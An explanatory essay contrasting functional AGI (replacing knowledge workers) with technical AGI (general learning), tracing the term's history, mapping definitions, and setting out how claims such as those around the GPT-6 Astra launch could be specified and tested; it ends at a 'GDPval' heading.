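# Functional and technical AGI: replacing knowledge workers versus learning in general

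## The two meanings of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence, unlike programs that can only play chess or recognise faces. Researchers, companies and journalists use the term in two senses. In the first, AGI is a system that can do the job of a person who works with information, by whatever method. In the second, it is a system that can learn unfamiliar things and apply what it has learned in new situations. The two abilities go together in people, since a new analyst becomes useful by learning the firm's business, but a machine can have one without the other and so be AGI in only one sense.

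### Miessler's functional and technical AGI

In February 2025, the engineer and essayist Daniel Miessler gave the two senses separate names in *Functional vs. Technical AGI*. Miessler (2025) defines functional AGI as "an AI system that can replace a knowledge worker from 2022". A knowledge worker is someone whose job is mainly handling information, such as an analyst, programmer or lawyer. Technical AGI is a system that can generalise its knowledge and learning to challenges it has never seen. Miessler declines to define this kind precisely because he does not feel qualified to "nail it down". He does not specify how unfamiliar the challenges must be, how much practice the system may have or how well it must perform. François Chollet, and before him Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, have offered more exact definitions of intelligence.

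Miessler is more concrete about functional AGI. The replacement worker goes through employee onboarding, meets its coworkers and joins Zoom calls. It takes direction from management, works with peers, writes code and tests other programmers' code. It also takes feedback, changes direction when the scope of a project changes, sends updates to its managers and writes reports. Only a few of these activities produce finished work for a manager or client. Most involve fitting into an organisation, and Miessler adds that such a workplace could change from one day to the next, so even functional AGI has to cope with a fair amount of change.

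He is not interested in how the system copes, and his example of this requires some vocabulary. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which developers adjust by running it on data. Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast amount of text. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) describes how developers usually then tune the model on selected examples, and after that on people's preferences, typically through reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

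An *agent* is a model running in a loop. Surrounding software, called the *harness*, gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it selects, such as a web search, and returns the results so that it can select the next action. The harness also provides the model's tools, memory and instructions, and controls what input the model receives at each step. *Orchestration* is software that splits work among several models or agents and combines their results. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

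Miessler would count a system of 319 different models as AGI in the sense that matters if it worked at the level of a decent knowledge worker, even if elaborate orchestration only made it look like one general intelligence. His reason is that someone has still lost a good job or failed to get one, whether the cause is "alien intelligence, smoke, mirrors, or duct tape". Citing Forbes, he puts the number of knowledge workers who could be affected at a billion. His argument is about which definition should concern people who care about employment, and it doesn't show that 319 narrow models could do a knowledge worker's job. Miessler also expects functional AGI to arrive first, and thinks that technical AGI, if it came first, would bring functional AGI with it. He gives little argument for either claim.

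In March 2026, Miessler restated the pair as soft and hard AGI in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (Miessler, 2026). Soft AGI is a product or open-source project that "emulates learning generality well enough to replace knowledge workers". Hard AGI is a technology that actually achieves human-level learning generality, so it can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as any human.

Both definitions changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, functional AGI only had to replace the worker, and the appearance of generality came up only in the example of the 319 models. The definition now includes emulating learning generality, which means behaving enough like a general learner for the purpose, without the general learning that would produce that behaviour in a person. A program that takes over a payroll clerk's fixed routine and never has to learn anything new has replaced a knowledge worker,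 so it arguably meets the 2025 definition, but it hardly emulates learning generality. The technical definition now sets a standard of performance. A machine that learned new things about as well as an ordinary adult would meet the 2025 definition but fall well short of "any human" in 2026. The 2026 wording also omits the year 2022, which had fixed what sort of worker the machine had to match.

Although the wording of the definitions has changed, functional AGI still means an AI system that can replace a typical knowledge worker, however it works internally. Technical AGI still means one that can generalise its knowledge and learning to new challenges. Miessler reserves "AGI" for the soft, functional kind because he cares more about people than about computer science, and because he thinks employers do not care which kind they buy. He expected one or more such commercial products in 2026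 or 2027, and expected them to work 160 hours a week, compared with a person's 40.

### Where the two ideas come from

Neither idea was new in 2025. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which treats it, along with molecular manufacturing, as a technology that could destabilise relations between states. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing, and advanced AI even more so, to make wage labour and global markets "evaporate as the organizing principles of the world system". For Gubrud, it mattered that such machines could replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. This is close to the functional meaning, with generals and factory managers among the workers replaced.

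The phrase spread from a second coinage, which Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel, who did much to popularise the phrase, was editing a book on powerful AI with Cassio Pennachin around 2002. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He avoided the existing term "strong AI" because it made everyone else's systems sound weak, and because philosophers already used it for the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel conceded that no real system would ever be totally general.

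The researchers who gathered under the name AGI emphasized learning. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates, Wang (2007) quotes a 2007 statement he made with Goertzel that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem, but "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". By this definition, a system that is very bad at a task today can still qualify if experience would make it competent.

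Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the same idea into a list of requirements. The first is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent; it may change a great deal over time, but it has to make the changes itself. The agent must also learn incrementally as it operates, and its environment must be open, so that it cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Their negative examples were two famous IBM systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not readily apply that skill to anything else. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but moving its technology to insurance or call centres would have taken substantial reprogramming, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task.

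The functional idea also has a forerunner in the work of Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for human, with an "employment test". To pass, programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and progress would be measured by the fraction of jobs they could do, according to a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. The sample jobs on one of Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner and receptionist, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so his test extended well beyond knowledge work. He later relaxed the test to require only that machines be capable of automating a job, whether or not anyone actually automated it, since many present jobs were likely to disappear anyway, as making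 buggy whips had.

Nilsson's goal was functional, but he wanted to reach it through technical AGI. In the abstract of the same article, which Adams and colleagues adopted as their practical goal, he argued against achieving automation by building special-purpose systems. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with limited built-in abilities and learn any of thousands of jobs as people do. Miessler's 319 models could in principle meet the functional goal, but they are the kind of special-purpose systems Nilsson advised against.

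A similar mixture appears in *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It describes a "Kludge AI", made by joining many of the best narrow programs into one system. Like individual people, this system would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI nonetheless used a technical criterion to deny it general intelligence, because it would not necessarily be able to handle somewhat arbitrary problems or transfer learning from one domain to another. For a testable working definition, however, the article leaned towards Nilsson's employment test, and suggested a list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each. A kludge that passed all the exams would therefore count as AGI under this test, despite not meeting the technical criterion.

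Researchers had seen the possibility of such a mismatch long before. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to penetrate to the core of human intellect. They cautioned that there might be a trick that was "supremely effective" but quite unlike human thought, as the wheel is unlike the human leg, though they saw no sign of one. Chess programs later overtook the best human players without gaining general intelligence.

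### How the term slipped

The term is commonly said to have later shifted in meaning from the ability to learn to the ability to do jobs. *Retiring "AGI"*, a blog essay that proposes dropping the term, says that AGI in the 2000s meant a machine that learns new tasks, transfers knowledge and adapts, and that in the 2020s it means a system that does most economically valuable work. This fairly describes where the emphasis lay in each period, but the economic meaning had already appeared in Gubrud's writing in 1997 and Nilsson's in 2005. It gained emphasis when companies with large budgets took it up.

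The meaning of AGI has also shifted in other ways, as the journalist George Musser shows in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2026 after OpenAI suggested that its newest model might amount to AGI. He writes that for decades the field responded to each advance by redrawing the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading laboratories now try to erase it. People have also come to confuse generality with superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people who speak of AGI today mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

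Musser treats generality and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that basis, Agüera y Arcas holds that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model trained only to predict words can do an open-ended range of things nobody trained it for. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher who co-wrote the 2012 roadmap, disagrees. He says a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Agüera y Arcas judges a model by the range of things it can do once trained, and Bach by how much data and computation it needed to get there, so more examples of impressive performance would do little to resolve their disagreement.

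Some writers think only the economic meaning is worth keeping. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She sees it as an outdated concept that refers to nothing real, since scientists now break intelligence down into separate capabilities. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post of October 2025, grants much of this but argues that AGI still makes sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, but everyone knows what one is, and word processors changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly be a package that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. If that is right, functional AGI could exist even if technical AGI turned out to be a confused idea.

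### A map of definitions: DO and LEARN

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) maps the many definitions of AGI on two axes. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models lead to human-level intelligence, is a co-author. The vertical axis separates systems that can *do* tasks out of the box from systems that can *learn* to do them. The horizontal axis is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The definitions fall into three clusters, called Adaptive Generalists (efficient learning in open environments), Cognitive Mirrors (matching the breadth of human thought) and Economic Engines (useful, valuable work).

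The table classifies several definitions by these two questions. It includes Miessler's two definitions, OpenAI's charter, a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, Legg and Hutter's definition, Chollet's definition, and the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose. The last two rows are based on Miessler's wording, since he is not on Goldfeder and colleagues' map.

| Definition | DO or LEARN | Range of tasks |
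|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | DO | Important things humans can do |
| Hendrycks and co-authors: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | DO | Cognitive things humans can do |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | DO | Anything computable |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring new skills | LEARN | A stated scope, with humans as the reference |
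| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapting to exceed humans at any human task, and to useful tasks beyond | LEARN | Human tasks and other useful ones |
| Miessler: functional AGI | DO | A knowledge worker's job |
| Miessler: technical AGI | LEARN | Unfamiliar challenges, range unstated |

Miessler's two kinds differ on both axes at once, and this hides some other possibilities. Nilsson's educable systems belong in the combination of learning with paid jobs: they arrive knowing little and master whatever post they are put in. Legg and Hutter's definition pairs doing with the widest possible range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which is a statement about doing and has no mention of money. *Retiring "AGI"* is therefore wrong to group DeepMind with OpenAI as users of the economic definition. (Readers who consult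 the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues should also know that its table of definitions lists OpenAI's sentence twice, the first time under the names of Meredith Ringel Morris and her co-authors, who proposed a different one.)

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a LEARN definition. They argue that it comes with an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while a DO definition requires testing an ever-growing list of performances. This objection is sound for a phrase like "most economically valuable work", but it is weaker for functional AGI in a particular job, because a job has a bounded set of duties and employers already judge how well people carry them out. Speed of adaptation is also a less simple measure than it sounds, since two systems may start with very different amounts of relevant knowledge.

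Goldfeder and colleagues also claim, more radically, that human intelligence is not general at all. They write that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, in their example, is superb at chess only compared with other humans, and it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with the limited time, memory and attention people actually have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of this disagreement is over the word "general". Technical AGI as Miessler describes it requires only the ability to extend learning to unfamiliar challenges, and both sides agree that people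 can do this across a wide range of tasks.

The map deliberately leaves out inner experience. Goldfeder and colleagues mention a possible third axis, from observable capability to subjective understanding, but set it aside because it offers no falsifiable test. Technical AGI in Miessler's sense does not require consciousness either. *Retiring "AGI"* does include it, contrasting economic automation with a continually learning mind that is also self-aware and has its own goals. A system could be an excellent general learner without meeting that description.

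### Labels that mean different things

The names "functional" and "technical" are Miessler's and have no official standing. Donoso, writing about training models on recordings of brain activity, contrasts functional AGI with *structural* AGI. Structural AGI would replicate the structure of the human brain, or find an equivalent architecture, so that the system could acquire its own knowledge and develop to the human level. Functional AGI would replicate only the brain's functions, across a wide range of tasks, at the level of knowledgeable individuals. Learning belongs mostly to the structural kind, much as it belongs to Miessler's technical kind. But Donoso defines functional AGI as broadly matching human cognition, without reference to jobs, and he holds that current models lack the generality and adaptability it requires.

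Envisioning's glossary entry *Functional AGI* defines the term differently from Miessler. It also begins with economically valuable tasks, but adds that the system would apply lessons from one context to entirely novel situations, without human intervention or engineering for the specific task. Applying lessons to novel situations is close to Miessler's definition of technical AGI. The ban on task-specific engineering may exclude the 319 models, if making them pass for one worker took engineering for each part of the job. The same system could then be functional AGI for Miessler but not for Envisioning, even if both agreed on what it can do.

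## Fixing what a claim of AGI is claiming

A system can be AGI by one definition and not by another, so the claim "this is AGI" is too vague to check. Someone judging it can first ask what decision depends on it, then choose the definition relevant to that decision, and then write the claim out in full. Test scores become useful only after that, because the full claim determines which scores are relevant.

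### Starting from the decision

An accountancy firm deciding whether to replace departing bookkeepers with an AI product needs to know whether the product can do their work for less than their wages. That is a functional question, and the firm doesn't need to know whether the product can learn unrelated tasks. A hospital that wants help with a disease nobody has described before has a technical question, because the system can't have learned from earlier cases. A ministry planning for unemployment also has a functional question, but about hundreds of occupations.

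Some decisions don't depend on whether a system is AGI in either sense. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Fried (2026) explains in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had concluded the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. That precaution would make just as much sense for a program that could do nothing else. Schools may be in a similar position. Bauschard (2026) argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it satisfies every definition of AGI. A teacher deciding whether to keep assigning take-home essays only needs to know whether the system can write them.

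If the decision depends on AGI, the full claim is roughly that a particular system, set up in a particular way, does specified tasks at least as well as a specified person, with a given failure rate, cost and amount of human help, and with or without learning on the job. Someone has to choose each of these details.

### The settings

Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM guide updated in July 2026, object that definitions based on what people can do are ambiguous: "which tasks? Which people?" Answering the second question means choosing a reference worker, the person with whom the system is compared. An average adult is a poor standard for professional work because most adults can't do tasks such as auditing a bank. An average member of the occupation makes more sense for hiring decisions, since that is whom the employer would otherwise hire.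 An expert standard suits work in which mistakes have serious consequences or nobody senior would catch them.

A skill level such as "entry-level" means little unless the occupation is also given. Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better surrounding software. In the end, none of them thought this more likely than not, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, an engineer's critical commentary on the Astra launch. An entry-level researcher at an AI laboratory is much harder to match than an experienced worker in many clerical jobs.

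The reference worker also needs a date. Miessler chose 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year, so his worker did the job almost entirely without chatbots. A fixed date lets people compare claims from different years. But an employer today would be choosing between the system and a person who already uses AI tools and may be much faster, so a system could beat the 2022 worker and still not be worth buying.

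The range of occupations is hard to state precisely. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open how to measure "most." Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 out of 100 occupations, but those 60 employ only a fifth of the workforce. The system does most of the work if every occupation counts equally, but not if occupations are weighted by employment. Weighting them by wages might change the answer again. A claim about a single occupation is easier to test and is all that one employer needs, while the ministry needs a claim about many occupations. A technical claim covers a range of unfamiliar tasks, and it should specify how much they differ from the tasks in the system's training. For example, a new card game is hardly unfamiliar to a system trained on thousands of card games.

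A claim of AGI can be about a bare model, a product built around it, or a group of agents, and the choice can change a score considerably. Tech Trenches reports that when the security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on software vulnerabilities, the model scored 59.8% for working code and 19% for security in the Claude Code harness, but 72.6% and 29% in Cursor. For a functional claim, the product is the natural unit, because it is what an employer buys. Bauschard points out that people rely on notebooks, calculators and institutions, so it isn't obvious why a machine should have to give up its tools to qualify. General tools such as a notebook seem equally fair in a technical claim, but hints about the particular task are not, because then the programmers who wrote the harness have done some of the learning. A group of agents can count in either case, provided the claim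 includes the costs and errors of the whole group.

Reliability matters because jobs consist of many steps. If closing a company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish without an error in only about 36% of months (0.95²⁰). People make mistakes too, so a fair standard is the reference worker's error rate and ability to notice and repair errors. An average success rate can also hide which tasks a system fails at. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described current AI earlier in 2026 as "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some very basic ones. An average may be good enough for work that somebody checks anyway, but a claim that covers unchecked work also needs a limit on serious failures.

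Brockman argued at the Astra launch that it no longer makes sense to compare prices per token, the fragment of text by which companies bill for their models. He said customers want "the price per task". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) gives Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is more than many competitors charge. To put Brockman's argument into a formula, suppose each attempt costs *a* in computing and *c* in human checking, and passes the check with probability *p*, and that the customer tries again after each failure. The expected cost of one acceptable result is (*a* + *c*)/*p*. If checking costs $20 per attempt, a model that costs $2 per attempt and passes half the time costs $44 per acceptable result, whereas a model that costs $10 and passes nine times in ten costs about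 $33.

Researchers often leave out what a system costs to run. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, cites 2025 work which found that existing evaluations failed to account for differences in running costs. Leaving cost out is reasonable when the question is only what is possible, since computing may become cheaper. But a claim that a system can now replace workers has to include cost.

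A claim of AGI should also specify how much human supervision is allowed. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as separate from learning and adaptation. A fair allowance is the amount of a manager's time that the reference worker would take up, since employees also receive instructions, ask questions and have their work reviewed. Some interruptions are desirable. OpenAI describes Astra as filling routine gaps in its instructions from context and asking when a missing detail could materially affect the outcome, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. But the allowance shouldn't cover an expert who finds the system's mistakes, because then the system hasn't replaced the expert. The engineer behind Tech Trenches complains that the models' answers read well but miss the detail that decides whether a fix works. That is one person's experience,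 but it shows why a log of human interventions should record when an expert had to catch such a mistake.

The remaining question is whether the system must keep learning after release. A model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, although the harness can save notes for it to read later. Fixed weights may not be an obstacle in a job with a stable routine, but they matter more for an account manager, who should know the clients much better in December than in January. Bergmann and Downie write that a true AGI would learn from new experiences in real time, as children and even many animals do. A weaker but still coherent technical claim is that the system can work out an unfamiliar problem within one session, whether or not it remembers the solution the next day. Both claims are about learning, but a buyer who confused them could be badly disappointed.

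### Definitions that carry consequences

A few definitions of AGI have practical consequences, because a company's mission, a payment, a legal duty or a forecast depends on them. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where the company promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. Both parts belong to the functional sense of AGI, and the definition doesn't include learning.

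The Charter leaves most of the other settings open. It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform or at what cost. Bergmann and Downie, drawing on a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, add that it omits abilities whose economic value is hard to define, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company doesn't count physical labour. Bergmann and Downie also ask whether a system "outperforms" humans at work that it could do well but that nobody would let it do, for legal or ethical reasons.

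For several years, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft also contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

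The clause no longer exists. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the phrase about progress to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. The old profit test was easier to audit than the Charter, but it measured neither kind of AGI, because a company could earn $100 billion from one excellent narrow product, or build a general learner and fail to sell it.

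European law uses a similar name for something much less demanding. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model", roughly, as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for integration into many other systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Companies that place such models on the market must document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act's definition requires neither a comparison with a human worker nor a test of learning, so a model far short of AGI in either sense can qualify. Calling a model AGI doesn't trigger an inspection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI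 has arrived*, notes that Europe has no check before release and that the American review is voluntary.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a far higher threshold in its surveys of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required AGI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a functional standard that compares AI with expert workers. Requiring "every" occupation is much stricter than the Charter's "most", because AGI is delayed if the best people still outperform AI in just one. Quoting a forecast date without this threshold can wrongly suggest that ordinary office jobs are safe until then.

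*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of how AI could change firms, sets the lowest human-level threshold of the group. Its co-author Shane Legg suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. The paper uses "minimal AGI" for AI that at least matches the average person working alone, both in competence and in coordination (how well an agent works with others). Such AI does not exceed the best human at every task, and its coordination stays below the level at which output per worker would keep rising however large a firm became.

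In their worked example, workers have one score for coding, *y*₁, and one for writing, *y*₂. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two:

*L* = 2 / (1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂)

This formula penalises a weak skill heavily. A specialist coder with 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, and the average over all 14 workers in the example is about 1.69. An AI with 2 for each skill would have a competence of 2 and clear that part of the threshold, even though it codes far worse than any of the specialist coders and no company would hire it as one. Minimal AGI is therefore closest to the functional sense, since it concerns what an agent can do, but it describes all-round ability rather than fitness for a particular job. The example takes the ability scores as given, so it doesn't cover whether the AI could acquire a new ability.

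| Definition | Nearest sense | What depends on it | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Functional | The company's mission | Which humans, which work, cost, learning |
| Reported 2023 profit test | Neither (ability to earn profits) | Microsoft's rights and payments, until April 2026 | Breadth, autonomy, learning |
| EU's general-purpose AI model | Neither (breadth of tasks) | Legal duties of providers | Comparison with human workers, learning |
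| Forecasting Research Institute's threshold | Functional, at expert level | Published forecasts | Ability to learn new work |
| Minimal AGI | Functional, but without a particular job | Results of an economic model | Reliability, supervision, learning |

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 left it unclear whether OpenAI was claiming AGI. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard notes, but Brockman closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He also said "For me personally, I do think we're there", while leaving users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier,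 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times.

Bauschard reads Brockman's line as a historical claim. People may one day date the AGI era from Astra, just as the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked some features of later ones. That is a fair reading, but only hindsight could confirm the claim, and people have decisions to make now. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that OpenAI was approaching a planned stock-market listing. Investors were therefore among those who had to decide how much weight to give the phrase.

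A functional version of the claim would be that GPT-6 Astra, as a product with access to a computer, can do the work of an average professional from 2022 in most knowledge occupations, for months at a time, with no more errors or supervision than that professional and at a lower total cost. It would need:

- a sample of occupations that reflects how many people work in each
- finished work from Astra and from paid professionals, with judges who don't know which is which
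- long trials in which priorities change and earlier decisions have later consequences
- a record of serious errors and human interventions, for Astra and for the professionals
- the full cost of acceptable work, including checking and correction.

OpenAI published some evidence of this kind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Tech Trenches reports that Astra scored 41.4%, up from 13.3%, on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. The improvement is large, but Astra still earned less than half the marks on that benchmark, and a success rate doesn't show how a professional would have done on the same tasks. TechRepublic and Tech Trenches both report that OpenAI's launch materials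 contained no result for GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval is the benchmark closest to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, though its omission isn't evidence that Astra would have done badly.

A technical version would be that Astra, in a harness containing nothing specific to the task, can learn unfamiliar tasks in many fields from about as much experience as an ordinary adult needs, and can use what it learns elsewhere. The evidence would be quite different:

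- tasks that its developers could not have included in training, even in a similar form
- a count of the instructions, attempts and examples that Astra and the human comparison group each received
- tasks from several fields, including some without fixed rules
- later tasks that show whether earlier learning helps
- a repeat test after a delay, if the claim includes learning after release.

ARC-AGI-3 was the closest thing in the launch materials to a test of the technical claim. It is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the abilities it tests. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. According to Business Standard, ARC Prize has cautioned that even this result does not prove AGI, because the environments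 are closed and rule-bound. The benchmark tests only part of what the technical claim covers.

Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. His definition was modest. It required an agent to create a billion-dollar app that is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "0%", according to R&D World.

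Huang's definition has the merit of making it roughly clear what would satisfy it. It concerns an economic result, so it is closer to the functional sense, but it requires only one success. Suppose each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing such an app. Among 100,000 independent attempts, at least one success would be almost certain, yet no employer would want a worker who failed 9,999 times out of 10,000. Hardly any knowledge workers have made a billion-dollar app either, and those who haven't are still good at their jobs. Bergmann and Downie describe a related test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. They accept that success would probably show ingenuity, but consider a single economic result too narrow a measure of intelligence.

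### Proving one sense and announcing the other

The most common error in claims of AGI is to present evidence for AGI in one sense and then claim AGI in the other. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 did so well on Chollet's ARC benchmark, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, that some people asked whether the company had achieved AGI. Fortune (2024) reports that Chollet firmly said no, because o3 still could not solve a "fair number" of simple tasks. His objection concerned the technical sense of AGI. Someone using OpenAI's own definition could have added that solving abstract puzzles is not the same as doing most economically valuable work.

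The Astra launch made the same confusion likely. OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system can do, but its *GPT-6 Astra* emphasizes near-perfect scores in advanced mathematics, unfamiliar game environments and the exploitation of software flaws. News reports can blur the two meanings further. Hindustan Times first gives the Charter's definition and later describes the idea behind AGI as a system that can transfer its reasoning and knowledge across many domains. A reader could easily conclude from a high score on unfamiliar problems that Astra could do most jobs.

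Miessler expects technical AGI to lead to functional AGI, and a system that learned new work as well as people do would have a head start on replacing knowledge workers. But it could replace them only if it could also get the information a new employee gets, retain what it learned long enough to be useful, and cost less than the employee. A benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles doesn't establish any of these conditions.

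Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, points to models that can't label the parts of an elephant, or that draw five hands when asked for three. These failures, reported by R&D World, are good evidence against the claim Marcus disputes, that the models have human-like general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that a clerk's job is safe, because processing invoices doesn't require drawing or labelling pictures.

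## Testing a system on samples of office work

Functional AGI is about the work a system can do, so a natural test is to give the system real assignments and compare its results with what a professional produced from the same materials. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks that do this. They score the *deliverable*, the finished work that goes to a client or manager, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design.

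### Sampling the work and hiding who did it

Suppose an insurer wants to test a system on the work of its claims analysts. It could list everything the analysts delivered last year and draw 100 items at random, because a manager choosing by hand would probably pick tidy examples that are easy to explain. For each item, the insurer would recover the instructions and files that the analyst had at the start. It also has to remove anything written after that point, because a file that contains the final settlement would show the system the answer.

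The system then works from the same instructions and files. In *blind pairwise grading*, another claims analyst compares the two reports with the names removed and picks the better one or declares a tie. A grader who knew which report came from a machine might mark it down out of loyalty to colleagues, or forgive its mistakes because it did better than expected.

A system doesn't need 100% to match the professionals. If graders declare a tie in a fraction *t* of comparisons, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win half of the rest. Its share of wins and ties would be

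*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

If a fifth of comparisons are ties, a system whose work is as good as the human's would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. The insurer could check this by having a second analyst redo some of the items and grading the two human versions against each other in the same way.

### GDPval

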